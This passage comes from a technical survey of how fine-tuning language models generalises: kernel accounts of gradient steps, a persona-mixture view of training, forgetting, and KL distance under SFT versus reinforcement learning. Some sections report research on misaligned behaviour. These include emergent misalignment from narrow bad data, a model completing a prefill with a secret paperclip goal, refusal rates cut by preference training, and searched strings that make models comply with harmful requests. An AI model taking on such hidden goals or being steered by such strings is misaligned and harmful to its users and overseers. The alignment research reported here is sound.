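In this example, the classifier also trains on images of 9s, and each of those steps lowers the probability of "4" for them, which limits the errors. If the training set contained only 4s, no training step would counteract the rise in the probability of "4" on images of 9s. Fine-tuning a language model is closer to this second case, because most possible prompts and responses are absent from the data and never produce a residual of their own.

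### A worked case with fixed features

The kernel takes a simple form if only the last layer of the model trains. That layer multiplies a matrix $W$ by a feature vector $h$, the model's internal summary of the context, to produce the logits $z = Wh$. A step at context $u$ changes the matrix by $\eta\, r_u h_u^\top$. At another context the logits therefore change by

$$\Delta z(o) = \eta\,(h_o \cdot h_u)\, r_u$$

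where $h_o \cdot h_u$ is the inner product of the two feature vectors, found by multiplying matching components and adding up. The kernel is this one number times the identity matrix, so the observed context receives the trained context's residual, scaled up or down.

In the four-output example from the discussion of competition, the model learned the third output and the residual was (−0.50, −0.30, +0.85, −0.05). Suppose the model gives the four outputs probabilities of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.80 at a second prompt. With a feature similarity of 0.8 and a step size of 1, the logits at the second prompt change by (−0.40, −0.24, +0.68, −0.04).

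| Output | Before | Similarity 0.8 | Similarity 0 | Similarity −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.050 | 0.032 | 0.050 | 0.073 |
| Second | 0.050 | 0.038 | 0.050 | 0.062 |
| Third (taught elsewhere) | 0.100 | 0.190 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| Fourth | 0.800 | 0.740 | 0.800 | 0.815 |

The third output's probability nearly doubles at a prompt where it wasn't taught. This is the simplest mechanism for priming, in which a newly taught word becomes more likely in contexts outside the training data. If the similarity between the two prompts is zero, the probabilities don't change, and if it is negative, the taught output's probability halves.

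The negative part of the residual also affects other prompts. At the trained prompt, the first output was the most probable wrong answer, so the step sharply lowered its probability. Suppose this output is the right answer at a third prompt, where the four outputs have probabilities of 0.80, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05. If the similarity is again 0.8, the step lowers the first output's probability from 0.80 to 0.65. Correcting a mistake at one prompt can therefore make a correct answer at another less likely. The drop is larger here than in the table because, before the step, the first output was more probable than the fourth at the trained prompt.

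### Whole responses

A response is a series of contexts, each made up of the prompt and the tokens so far. Under teacher forcing, Ren and Sutherland can treat each position as a separate prediction and add up the effects. The change at position $m$ of an observed response is

$$\Delta \log p(o_m) \approx \eta\, A(o_m) \sum_{l=1}^{L} K(o_m, u_l)\, r_l$$

where $u_l$ is the context at position $l$ of the target and $r_l$ is the residual there. The kernel now compares prompts together with partial responses. Two answers to the same prompt can be similar or dissimilar, and the opening of a target can affect the middle of another response.

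The full kernel is enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each pair of positions has 2.5 billion entries, and two responses of 100 tokens have 10,000 pairs. But one doesn't need the whole matrix to predict the change in a particular response. The log-probability of a response $y_o$ changes by its own gradient times the change in the weights, and an SFT step moves the weights along the gradient of the target's log-probability. Hence

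$$\Delta \log \pi(y_o \mid x_o) \approx \eta\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_o \mid x_o) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_u \mid x_u)$$

which takes two gradient computations and an inner product. As Ren and Sutherland note, Pruthi and colleagues' TracIn method estimates the influence of a training example on a prediction from gradients, and Xia and colleagues used it to look for influential examples in instruction tuning.

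Swapping the two responses leaves the right-hand side unchanged. Starting from the same weights, a small step on a target raises the log-probability of its paraphrase by the same amount as an equal step on the paraphrase would raise that of the target. The effects of examples in one batch add up. Both properties hold for plain gradient descent. Most fine-tuning uses optimizers such as AdamW, which rescale each weight's step and carry over momentum from earlier examples. The kernel must then include the same rescaling.

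### What counts as similar

Two responses are "similar" in this account when their gradients point in similar directions. This depends on the model's weights and may not match a reader's judgement. Ren and Sutherland found an odd case of this when they fine-tuned models on different types of response and measured how the probabilities of the others changed. Training on a ChatGPT rewording of an answer affected other ChatGPT rewordings more than the original answer, even when the texts had quite different meanings. They suggest that ChatGPT's preferred phrases act as a kind of fingerprint.

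The fixed-feature case gives one reason why similarity in meaning might have little effect. The residual is positive only for the target token at each position. If a paraphrase uses the word "details" and the target never does, no step on the target raises the logit of "details" through the last layer, however similar the two contexts are. The probability of "details" can still rise if other tokens' logits fall further, but it can also fall.

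Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* by analyzing training on preference pairs. Raising the log-probability of one response may not change the log-probability of another with the same meaning but different tokens, or may even lower it. They tested the consequences by training the same language models to score answers in two ways. The first used an answer's log-probability relative to a reference model as its score, and the second applied a trained linear layer to the model's internal representation of the whole answer. Both used the same training data and loss.

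Across six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the log-probability judges did worse than the others when the test answers were paraphrases or translations of familiar kinds of answer, but about as well or better on mathematics and code. Since the linear-layer judges could handle paraphrases, the models' representations evidently contained the relevant meaning, but training changed the log-probabilities in a way that made less use of it. The experiment supports the account but does not test its equation, because it measured how well the judges ranked pairs of answers, not how far each answer's probability moved.

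Similarity between contexts is also hard to avoid. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues compared feature vectors from different responses to the same prompt. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, over 99% of the inner products were positive. So, at least in the last layer, a residual at one response almost always pushes the logits at another in the same direction. The cases in the zero and negative columns of the table above would be rare in this setting.

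### Output embeddings

Fine-tuning normally changes the feature vectors as well as the last layer. If separate weights produce the features and the read-out, the kernel has two parts:

$$K(o,u) = (h_o \cdot h_u)\, I + W M(o,u)\, W^\top$$

Here $M(o,u)$ measures how much training to change the feature vector at $u$ also changes the one at $o$. Each row of $W$ is the output embedding of one token, and its inner product with the feature vector gives that token's logit. Moving the features towards one token's embedding also raises the logits of tokens with similar embeddings, even if those tokens don't appear in the data.

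Razin and colleagues analyse a simplified version in which the feature vector at each context is a free parameter, independent of those at other contexts. They apply it to DPO on a pair of single-token answers. In the lookup table, a DPO step multiplies the probabilities of all tokens outside the pair by the same factor. With trainable features, each of these tokens gains or loses probability depending on how its embedding aligns with the chosen token's embedding minus the rejected token's.

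That difference can point toward a third answer. Suppose "No" has the embedding (2, 2), "Never" (3, 1) and "Yes" (−2, 2), and a training pair prefers "No" to "Never". The difference is (−1, 1), and its inner products with the three embeddings are 0 for "No", −2 for "Never" and 4 for "Yes". If the feature vector has length 1, the update to the last layer adds another 1 to the logit of "No" and subtracts 1 from that of "Never". Per unit of step size, the logits then change by +1, −3 and +4, so "Yes" gains the most. If the starting probabilities were 0.6 for "No", 0.1 for "Never" and 0.3 for "Yes", the weighted average logit change would be 1.5, and the probability of "No" would fall because its logit rises by only 1.

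Razin and colleagues saw something similar when they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and forms of "Yes" were among the tokens that gained most. They argue that subtracting two embeddings with similar meanings removes most of what they have in common, including the negation.

A small SFT step on the preferred answer alone can't lower that answer's probability in this way. Its log-probability changes by $\eta\, r_u^\top K(u,u)\, r_u$, which equals $\eta$ times the squared length of $J_u^\top r_u$ and so is never negative. This guarantee doesn't extend to other tokens. If a model is nearly certain of "Never" and SFT trains it on "No", the residual is close to +1 for "No" and −1 for "Never", almost the same push as in DPO. With the invented embeddings above and starting probabilities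 of 0.90 for "Never" and 0.05 for each of the others, the logit of "No" rises by 1.35 per unit of step size and that of "Yes" by 3.15. The experiments with "No" and "Never" concern preference training, and they establish only that real output embeddings can have the geometry this effect requires.

### Whether similarity stays the same

The equation describes a single step, but fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and the kernel changes with the weights at each one. To reason about a whole run, Ren and Sutherland assume that the *relative* influence of one example on all the others stays fairly stable. This assumption is weaker than that of a constant kernel, which they concede may be too strong for language models.

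They checked the assumption directly on the digit classifier. They took 20 images of each digit, computed the kernel for every pair of images after each of 1,000 epochs, and averaged its overall size for each pair of digits. The results were disorderly for roughly the first 30 epochs. After that, the sizes still changed a good deal, but their ranking stayed roughly the same, with 4 and 9 close together throughout. The kernel changed far less late in training, the stage they consider most like fine-tuning, than at the start.

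Calculating the kernel directly took too much computation for language models, so the experiments on them used a lower bound. The size of a product of matrices can't exceed the product of their sizes, so dividing the size of the observed change in log-probabilities by the sizes of $A$ and the residual gives a minimum for the size of $\eta K$. This bound was fairly stable across different types of response under both SFT and DPO. It is weaker evidence than the digit check, because a low value can mean either a small kernel or a large one whose effects cancelled out. The bound is also calculated from the same log-probability changes that the kernel is supposed to explain.

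A stricter test is to compare a fine-tuned model with its *linearisation*, an approximation that keeps the slopes at their starting values:

$$\bar f_\theta(x) = f_{\theta_0}(x) + \nabla f_{\theta_0}(x) \cdot (\theta - \theta_0)$$

where $\theta_0$ are the weights before fine-tuning. For the linearised model the kernel is exactly constant. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$ to keep the weights near their starting point. For squared loss and gradient descent they prove a bound on the gap between the two models' outputs. It is looser when the slopes change quickly or the starting error is large, and it grows with training time, so it guarantees little about a long run.

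They then measured the gap between the fine-tuned and linearised models for RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model, on classification tasks. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. Weaker penalties generally meant a wider gap. On a sentiment task, the KL divergence between the two models rose from 0.32 under the strongest penalty to 0.58 under the weakest, then dipped to 0.54 with no penalty.

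These gaps are fairly large for a choice between two labels. In natural logarithms, 0.54 is the divergence of a 96.5-to-3.5 split from an even one. On a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, the divergence without a penalty was 0.21. The paper's title is stronger than these results justify for ordinary, unpenalised fine-tuning, though linearisation may still get the direction of most changes right. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues cite earlier work by Malladi and colleagues in which fine-tuning only sometimes behaved like a linearised model.

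The assumption has better theoretical support for very wide networks. In *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, Sun and Raskutti (2026) prove that the kernel of such a network stays stable when fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, and that the linearisation error shrinks roughly in proportion to the inverse square root of the width. Earlier proofs mostly required random starting weights. Their network predicts a single number instead of a distribution over tokens, scales its attention scores differently from standard models, and trains at a learning rate that shrinks as the width grows. The result explains how a stable kernel is possible, but it doesn't establish whether a model of a given size is wide enough.

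The kernel is least likely to stay stable when the features have to change a lot. Two prompts with nearly the same wording but different answers may start with a similarity of 0.8. If training on both separates their feature vectors and lowers the similarity to 0.2, a forecast from the original kernel will overstate their later influence on each other fourfold. Ren's thesis also examines pretrained networks that receive a new output layer. In these networks, how the features move depends on the size and direction of the prediction gap when full training begins. Training only the new layer first changes both. Language-model SFT keeps the old output layer and usually starts with a smaller gap, but targets to which the model assigns very low probability make the gap large again and so risk large feature changes.

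### Prediction and hindsight

Before training, a researcher can compute the gradients for any two responses and predict how much a small first step on one will raise or lower the probability of the other. Predicting the effect of a whole run requires either that the relative influence between responses stay stable or that the researcher recompute the gradients during training. The prediction also depends on which weights are trained. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues write the kernel as a sum of one term per layer, so fine-tuning different layers on the same data can produce different side effects.

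The best evidence of advance prediction comes from preference training. Razin and colleagues derived a score for each preference pair from the feature vectors of the untrained model. They add up the feature vectors along the chosen response to get $H^+$, do the same along the rejected response to get $H^-$, and compute

$$\text{CHES} = H^+ \cdot H^- - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

A high score means that lowering the probability of the rejected response should also strongly lower that of the chosen response, relative to how much training on the chosen response raises it. DPO was run on subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The chosen responses became more likely at low scores, and their probability fell further as the score increased. Neither the number of edits separating the two texts nor the similarity of their final feature vectors predicted these changes.

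Razin and colleagues also used the score to prevent harm. DPO meant to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests had cut its refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, mostly because the pairs often contained two similar refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the rate instead. The score's prediction concerns the chosen response. They say their theory gives no simple general description of which other responses gain probability when answers have more than one token.

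Ren and Sutherland attribute rises in the probabilities of untrained answers to an upward pull from similar training examples, and later falls to a downward push on all other responses. Their SFT curves are a weak test of this explanation because, without a separate measurement of the kernel, the two effects can fit a curve of almost any shape.

Ren and Sutherland expected a very small kernel between random word sequences and a normal answer. But the probability of these sequences falls steadily during training, and competition at the first differing word explains only part of that fall. The rest requires a kernel of some size. Their lower bound is consistent with this, since training on natural text strongly affected the shuffled text, especially towards the end. In the equation, a response dissimilar to the target should be unaffected, so if its probability falls steadily, the kernel connects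 it to the target in an unfavourable direction.

The kernel also doesn't explain why a pretrained model treats two contexts as related. The cause might be shared words, a shared format, or something more abstract, such as the kind of person who would write both responses.

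## Fine-tuning as inference about the speaker or the task

Pretraining text comes from many different people, and what someone has written so far is evidence about what they will write next. To predict text well, a language model has to adjust its predictions to the kind of writer. On the inference account, fine-tuning uses the same ability, so it could raise the probability of two responses together if the same kind of speaker would give both, even if they share no words.

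### A mixture of speakers

*PICLe* (2024), which uses examples in the prompt to draw out a chosen persona, expresses a model's output as a weighted sum over personas, the characters or types of speaker that the model can simulate. With a finite number of speakers,

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_k w_k(x)\, p_k(y \mid x)$$

where $w_k(x)$ is the weight of speaker $k$ given the prompt and $p_k(y \mid x)$ is the probability that this speaker would give response $y$. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) gives a reason to expect this form. Pretraining brings the model's distribution closer to that of a corpus written mostly by people. With enough representative data and complete training, the model would match what people write next in each context, averaged over everyone who might have written that context.

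The formula implies little by itself, since any distribution can be split into a weighted sum in countless ways. The inference account also claims that fine-tuning mostly changes the weights, leaving the speakers as they were, and that the weights at different prompts move together. Either claim could be false. If each prompt had independent weights, for example, training on one prompt would not affect which speakers are likely at another.

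Bayes' rule gives the new weights after one training example:

$$w_k' = \frac{w_k\, p_k(y \mid x)}{\sum_j w_j\, p_j(y \mid x)}$$

A speaker gains weight if it gives the target a higher probability than the model as a whole does.

SFT takes gradient steps instead of applying this rule. To compare the two, suppose the weights come from a softmax over one score per speaker, $w_k = e^{a_k} / \sum_j e^{a_j}$, and training can change only these scores. The log-probability of the target is then

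$$\log p(y \mid x) = \log \sum_k e^{a_k}\, p_k(y \mid x) - \log \sum_k e^{a_k}$$

and its slope with respect to one score is

$$\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial a_k} = \rho_k - w_k, \qquad \rho_k = \frac{w_k\, p_k(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\rho_k$ is the speaker's *responsibility* for the target, meaning its share of the target's total probability. It equals the speaker's weight under Bayes' rule after one example. A gradient step therefore raises the score of every speaker whose responsibility exceeds its current weight. The slope resembles the residual from the discussion of competition, but with responsibilities in place of the one-hot target, because the data contain no label for the speaker who wrote the answer.

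Any other response depends on the same scores. If the weights are the same at both prompts, a small step on target $u$ changes the log-probability of an untrained response $o$ by

$$\Delta \log p(y_o) \approx \eta \sum_k \left(\rho_k^{o} - w_k\right)\left(\rho_k^{u} - w_k\right)$$

This is the shared-parameter equation for a model whose only trainable weights are the speaker scores. In this model, two responses count as similar if the same speakers account for both.

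### Three speakers and two training examples

Suppose a base model is a mixture of a careful, a careless and a malicious speaker, with weights 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Two training examples each contain a bad answer, which the three speakers would give with probabilities 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05. Their probabilities of giving both answers are 0.000001, 0.0001 and 0.0025. Multiplying these by the weights gives 0.9, 9 and 25 millionths, and dividing each product by their sum gives new weights of about 0.03, 0.26 and 0.72.

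Suppose the three speakers would give a harmful answer to an unrelated question with probabilities 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.2. The overall probability of that answer rises from about 0.002 to 0.14. The probability of a sensible warning, which the speakers would give with probabilities 0.2, 0.02 and 0.001, falls from 0.18 to 0.01. Neither answer is in the training data, and the calculation doesn't depend on their wording.

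The table compares Bayes' rule with gradient steps of size 1 on the same two examples, using the average of their gradients.

| | Careful | Careless | Malicious | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| Bayes, one example | 0.391 | 0.391 | 0.217 | 0.044 |
| Bayes, both examples | 0.026 | 0.258 | 0.716 | 0.144 |
| 5 gradient steps | 0.247 | 0.665 | 0.088 | 0.018 |
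| 11 gradient steps | 0.085 | 0.192 | 0.722 | 0.145 |

After eleven steps, gradient descent has given the malicious speaker about the same weight as Bayes' rule does, but the careless speaker gains more at first. The first step changes the three scores by −0.51, +0.30 and +0.21. The careless speaker's score rises most, although the malicious speaker is five times as likely to have written the examples, because the change in a score is proportional to the speaker's current weight and the malicious speaker starts with very little. A developer who stopped after five steps would have a mostly careless model.

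Gradient descent also continues after the eleventh step. Bayes' rule counts each example once, but every further pass of gradient descent through the same two examples moves more weight to the malicious speaker. In the limit, that speaker has all the weight and the harmful answer has a probability of 0.2. This is the maximum, because reweighting the speakers can't make an answer more likely than it is under the speaker most likely to give it.

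### The persona selection model

The most developed recent version of this view is the *persona selection model*, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic describe in *The Persona Selection Model*. They credit the idea to a series of earlier writers. In their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and fictional AI systems. Post-training, which includes both SFT and reinforcement learning, then refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose side of the dialogue the model writes when someone uses it. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt, and they expect the Assistant to become more like that character.

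Their evidence includes emergent misalignment, a form of generalisation in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model broadly harmful. They also cite an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model responded in German, although no training example showed this behaviour. Overlap in wording can hardly explain the result, since a description of the behaviour shares few tokens with the behaviour. The result supports inference about a speaker more clearly than it supports the mixture formula, because Pangolin was a new character and so had no existing weight to raise.

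More evidence comes from models behaving more like characters in the pretraining text than like anything developers would have rewarded. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors". Marks and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a response in which it was about to mention a secret goal, and the model continued with making paperclips, a stock example in stories about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged that goal. But these cases are suggestive at best, because a model could pick up such phrases from text about humans or AI without representing a speaker.

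Evidence from inside the models is more direct. Sparse autoencoders break a model's internal activity into features that often match recognisable concepts, and one trained on a base model usually still works on the post-trained version. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) found directions in models' activity, which they call persona vectors, for traits such as sycophancy. Activity shifts along the same vectors whether the trait comes from fine-tuning data, instructions or examples in the prompt. This result supports the inference account better than the other findings do, because prompting a model is literally conditioning it. Marks and colleagues warn that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make researchers overestimate how much post-trained models reuse them.

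The post leaves open how much of a model's behaviour the persona explains. On one extreme view, which it calls the shoggoth view after a fictional monster, the model has alien goals of its own and only plays the part of the Assistant. On the opposite view, the model is like an operating system that runs a simulation and has no goals, so all goal-directed behaviour comes from the simulated characters. An intermediate possibility is that the model learns a simple mechanism for switching between personas, which serves a goal that none of them has. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the post, adds the worry that longer and more intensive post-training will make models less persona-like.

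One experiment by Marks and colleagues counts against the strictest version of the view, on which fine-tuning only conditions a predictor of text. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a message written by the user. The message promises a harmless probability puzzle if a coin lands heads and a request for help with poisoning a water supply if it lands tails, and it stops just before giving the result. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across fifty variants, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. If fine-tuning only taught the model who the Assistant is, it should not change the predicted result of a coin flip in a user's message. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into other characters, which in terms of the mixture would mean that training changed speakers it should have left unchanged.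 They conclude that the view of fine-tuning as conditioning is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports.

### Forgetting as inference about the task

The components of the mixture can also be tasks. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed this in 2024 as an explanation of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model gets worse at old tasks as it learns new ones. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, summarise the proposal as follows: fine-tuning biases the model towards its newly acquired abilities, and the old abilities are still there. They add that the original evidence came from synthetic data and small transformers. For an instruction $i$, a written line of reasoning $r$ and abilities $c_n$, their own formula is

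$$P(r \mid i) = \sum_n p(r \mid c_n)\, p(c_n \mid i)$$

Forgetting could lower either the weight a model gives the old task or its ability to do that task. Suppose a model answers correctly 90% of the time when it treats a prompt as the old task, and never otherwise. If fine-tuning cuts the weight of the old task from 0.95 to 0.05, accuracy falls from about 86% to 4.5%. A different prompt that raised the weight to 0.9 would restore accuracy to 81%. If the model had lost the ability, no prompt would help. Researchers can therefore test this account by looking for a prompt that restores the old performance.

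Sun and colleagues ran two versions of it on models of 0.5 to 13 billion parameters that had learned a series of tasks. One of their examples shows why the inference account is attractive. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, a model output "Health and Wellness", a label from a task it had learned later, which was to sort questions by topic.

In the first version, they supplied the opening of a correct line of reasoning and let the model finish it. Accuracy rose with the share supplied, but reliable recovery on two such tasks required supplying 40% of the reasoning for the largest model and 80% for the smallest. They found that supplying more than 20% can give away information about the answer. At 20%, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models recovered only part of their former performance.

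In the second, they took 100 questions per task that a model had answered correctly before and now got wrong, and ran an automated search for a meaningless string to add to each prompt. With these strings, the models got about 90% or more right. But for each question, the search looked for a string that made the correct answer, or the first fifth of a correct line of reasoning, more probable. Such a search might succeed even if the model had lost the ability. Running the same search on a model that never learned the task would show how much of the 90% comes from the search alone. Marks and colleagues discuss strings found by the same method that make models comply with harmful requests. They suspect that these strings exploit bugs in the model without changing its inference about what the Assistant is like. If so, recovery with such strings is poor evidence that the prompt restored the right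 inference.

Solved examples in the prompt are a more natural way to tell a model which task is meant. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, conclude that forgetting comes mainly from activating the wrong function, and that training does not overwrite the old functions. They base this on function vectors, which summarise a task by the average output of the ten attention heads that matter most when the model sees examples of it. But their scores for four chat models are evidence against this conclusion. They trained each model on three different sequences of tasks and tested its general abilities with no examples in the prompt and with five. In all twelve cases, the score with examples fell, while the score without them fell less or rose. The worst case was Llama-2-7B-chat after a series of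 classification tasks, which lost 4.5 points without examples and 19.6 with them, and ended up scoring lower with five examples than with none.

If fine-tuning had only confused these models about which task was meant, five examples should have helped. Training on prompts without examples may well have damaged the models' ability to learn from examples, but that would be a lost ability, which contradicts the account. Jiang and colleagues also saw scores rebound during training. One model's score on an object-counting test dropped to 67% of its original level and had reached 122% two tasks later. The model may have learned something useful for counting from the later tasks, but it seems unlikely that it lost the ability completely and relearned it from scratch.

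Even when an ability comes back, the cause may not be inference about a task. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught a small transformer invented biographies of two groups of people. For each attribute, such as home town, the first group's answers came from one half of the possible values and the second group's from the other half. They then trained the model on new people whose answers all came from the second group's half. Its recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered without further training on that group, and then slowly declined.

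Palit and colleagues explain the collapse by a shift that all the old facts share. Questions about the same attribute have similar internal representations, so the first training steps push all of them in one direction, towards the half that contains the new answers. When they subtracted the average change in the old facts' logits, the collapse disappeared and only the slow erosion remained. In OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, removing the largest direction from each weight matrix's update mostly undid a similar collapse, whereas removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

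So fine-tuning can hide knowledge without erasing it, as the inference account requires, and the shared-parameter account can explain how this happens without a variable for the task. The two accounts may describe the same event. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, attribute many such drops to a loss of "task alignment" rather than of knowledge, and Palit and colleagues suggest that the common shift may be one concrete form of this loss. The erosion, however, comes from changes specific to each fact, and subtracting the shift does not repair it.

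### Objections and replies

Unlike Bayesian updating, gradient descent in the worked example favours speakers who already have weight and treats repetition as new evidence. In real training, the outcome also depends on which weights the developer trains, whereas a Bayesian update depends only on prior beliefs and evidence. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how often fine-tuned models show an unsafe persona on prompts from the training domain and on prompts from other domains. For a given increase in unsafe behaviour in the training domain, unsafe behaviour in other domains increased more when fine-tuning changed only a few early layers than when it changed only a few deeper layers. This held for all ten pairs of domains and across model families.

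A defender of this view can reply that it only has to predict the direction of the change correctly. In the same experiments, training that could change every layer often produced a regular relationship between the two rates, as one would expect if a single underlying quantity drove both. This reply is reasonable, but it means we can no longer use Bayes' rule to predict how large a side effect will be. Even the predicted order in which speakers gain probability may be wrong, as with the careless and malicious speakers after five steps.

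It is also easy to choose the speaker after seeing the result. If fine-tuning on insecure code had left models harmless in every other respect, one could have said that most people who write insecure code are inexperienced, not wicked, so the model had inferred an inexperienced speaker. Because the account can be made to fit either outcome, it explains neither. Bayes' rule limits this freedom somewhat, since the malicious speaker gains weight whenever it is more likely than the whole mixture to write such code. The rarity of malicious programmers affects only the size of the gain. But somebody has to estimate the probabilities before training. In principle, one could do this by, for example, prompting the base model to continue text by a writer described as malicious and measuring the probability it gives to the training answers.

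The strongest objection to the mixture formula is that training can produce behaviour that no component had. Changing the weights alone can multiply a response's probability by at most one over the smallest weight. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, SFT made targets more likely by a factor of about $e^{40}$, so reweighting alone would require a speaker with a weight of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ or less. A mixture with components that rare could fit any change. SFT evidently changes what the speakers say as well as their weights, at least at the trained prompts.

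It is less clear whether training adds new abilities. Marks and colleagues cite a study by Donoway and colleagues (2025) in which small pretrained models appeared to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch. They also cite one by Guo and colleagues (2025) in which models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data. Under the persona selection model, new skills are possible and count as things the Assistant has learned to do. That is sensible, but it limits the view's predictions to changes that depend on the speaker's character.

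### What would count against the view

The most direct test is to put the training examples in the base model's prompt instead of training on them. If fine-tuning is roughly conditioning, both procedures should make the same responses outside the training data more likely, even if the amounts differ. A response that regularly became more likely after fine-tuning but less likely with the prompt would be evidence against this view, provided the base model could use that many examples.

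Researchers can also test the inference account by keeping the target responses fixed and changing what they imply about the speaker. Insecure code that a user explicitly asks for is weak evidence of malice, so training on it should have milder effects on other prompts than training on the same code with an ordinary request. The inference account could not explain equal effects in the two cases. It also predicts similar side effects from two sets of answers that imply the same speaker in different words. If the side effects depended on shared words instead, similarity between gradients would be enough to explain them.

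## Distance between the training data and the model

Fine-tuning a model on two different sets of correct answers can teach it the same task but have very different side effects. According to the distance account, the side effects differ because of how far each set is from the base model's own output.

For a single target response, this distance has a simple form. If the data put all their probability on one response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the KL divergence of the data from the base model $\pi_0$ is

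$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{data} \,\|\, \pi_0) = -\log \pi_0(y \mid x)$$

This distance is also the SFT loss before the first training step. A response that the base model gives half the time is at a distance of 0.69, and one it gives once in a million samples is at 13.8.

### One answer among many good ones

SFT minimises the KL divergence with the data distribution as the first argument and the model's distribution as the second, which researchers call the *forward KL*. If the data has one response per prompt, a model that fits it perfectly gives that response all the probability, although tasks rarely require this.

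Suppose a base model gives ten equally good answers to a prompt a probability of 0.08 each and two wrong answers 0.10 each. If the training data contain only one of the good answers, a model that fits the data exactly gives that answer a probability of 1, and its divergence from the base model is −log 0.08, or 2.53. A model that drops the wrong answers and gives each good one 0.10 is also perfectly accurate, but its divergence is only 0.22.

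Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove that no perfectly accurate distribution is closer. For any distribution $q$ that gives probability only to the set $S$ of correct answers,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_0) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid S)\big) - \log \pi_0(S)$$

where $\pi_0(\cdot \mid S)$ is the base model's distribution with the wrong answers removed and the rest scaled up to sum to one. The last term doesn't depend on $q$, and the one before it is zero only if $q$ equals this rescaled distribution.

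Reinforcement learning moves a model towards the rescaled distribution. In its simplest form, the model samples an answer, a program checks it, and training raises the answer's log-probability if it is correct. In the lookup-table model, the average change in the logit of answer $i$ is

$$\Delta z_i = \eta\, \pi_0(S)\,\big(\pi_0(i \mid S) - \pi_0(i)\big)$$

At a step size of 1, this raises the logit of each good answer by 0.016 and lowers the logit of each wrong answer by 0.08. An SFT step on one good answer raises its logit by 0.92 and lowers the logits of the other nine equally good answers by 0.08 each.

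Answers that a model samples during its own training are *on-policy* data. Answers from people, other models or an earlier version of the same model are *off-policy*.

### Forgetting under SFT and reinforcement learning

Shenfeld and colleagues compared SFT with reinforcement learning on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, which they trained on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use (writing correct calls to software). For SFT, the worked answers came from DeepSeek R1 in mathematics and GPT-4o in chemistry. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores each answer against the others. They added no penalty for moving away from the base model. To measure forgetting, they tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks in areas such as common sense, general knowledge, instruction following and coding.

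They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached. Under reinforcement learning, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed as accuracy on the new task rose. Under SFT, those scores fell, most sharply in mathematics, where even small gains in accuracy came with large losses. SFT on the chemistry task showed the same trade-off in models of 7 and 14 billion parameters.

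To explain the difference, they looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. The best they found was the divergence between the base model $\pi_0$ and the tuned model $\pi$, averaged over prompts from the *new* task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The paper also calls this a forward KL, but with the base model in place of the data. In the language models, a quadratic function of this KL accounted for 71% of the variance in forgetting (R² = 0.71), even though the calculation uses no data from the old tasks.

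The closer fit, with an R² of 0.96, comes from a toy experiment. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small classifier on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing, then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. On the digit task, any label of the right parity counted as correct, so 0 and 8 were both correct labels for an image of a 4. One SFT dataset labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another used two labels for each parity.

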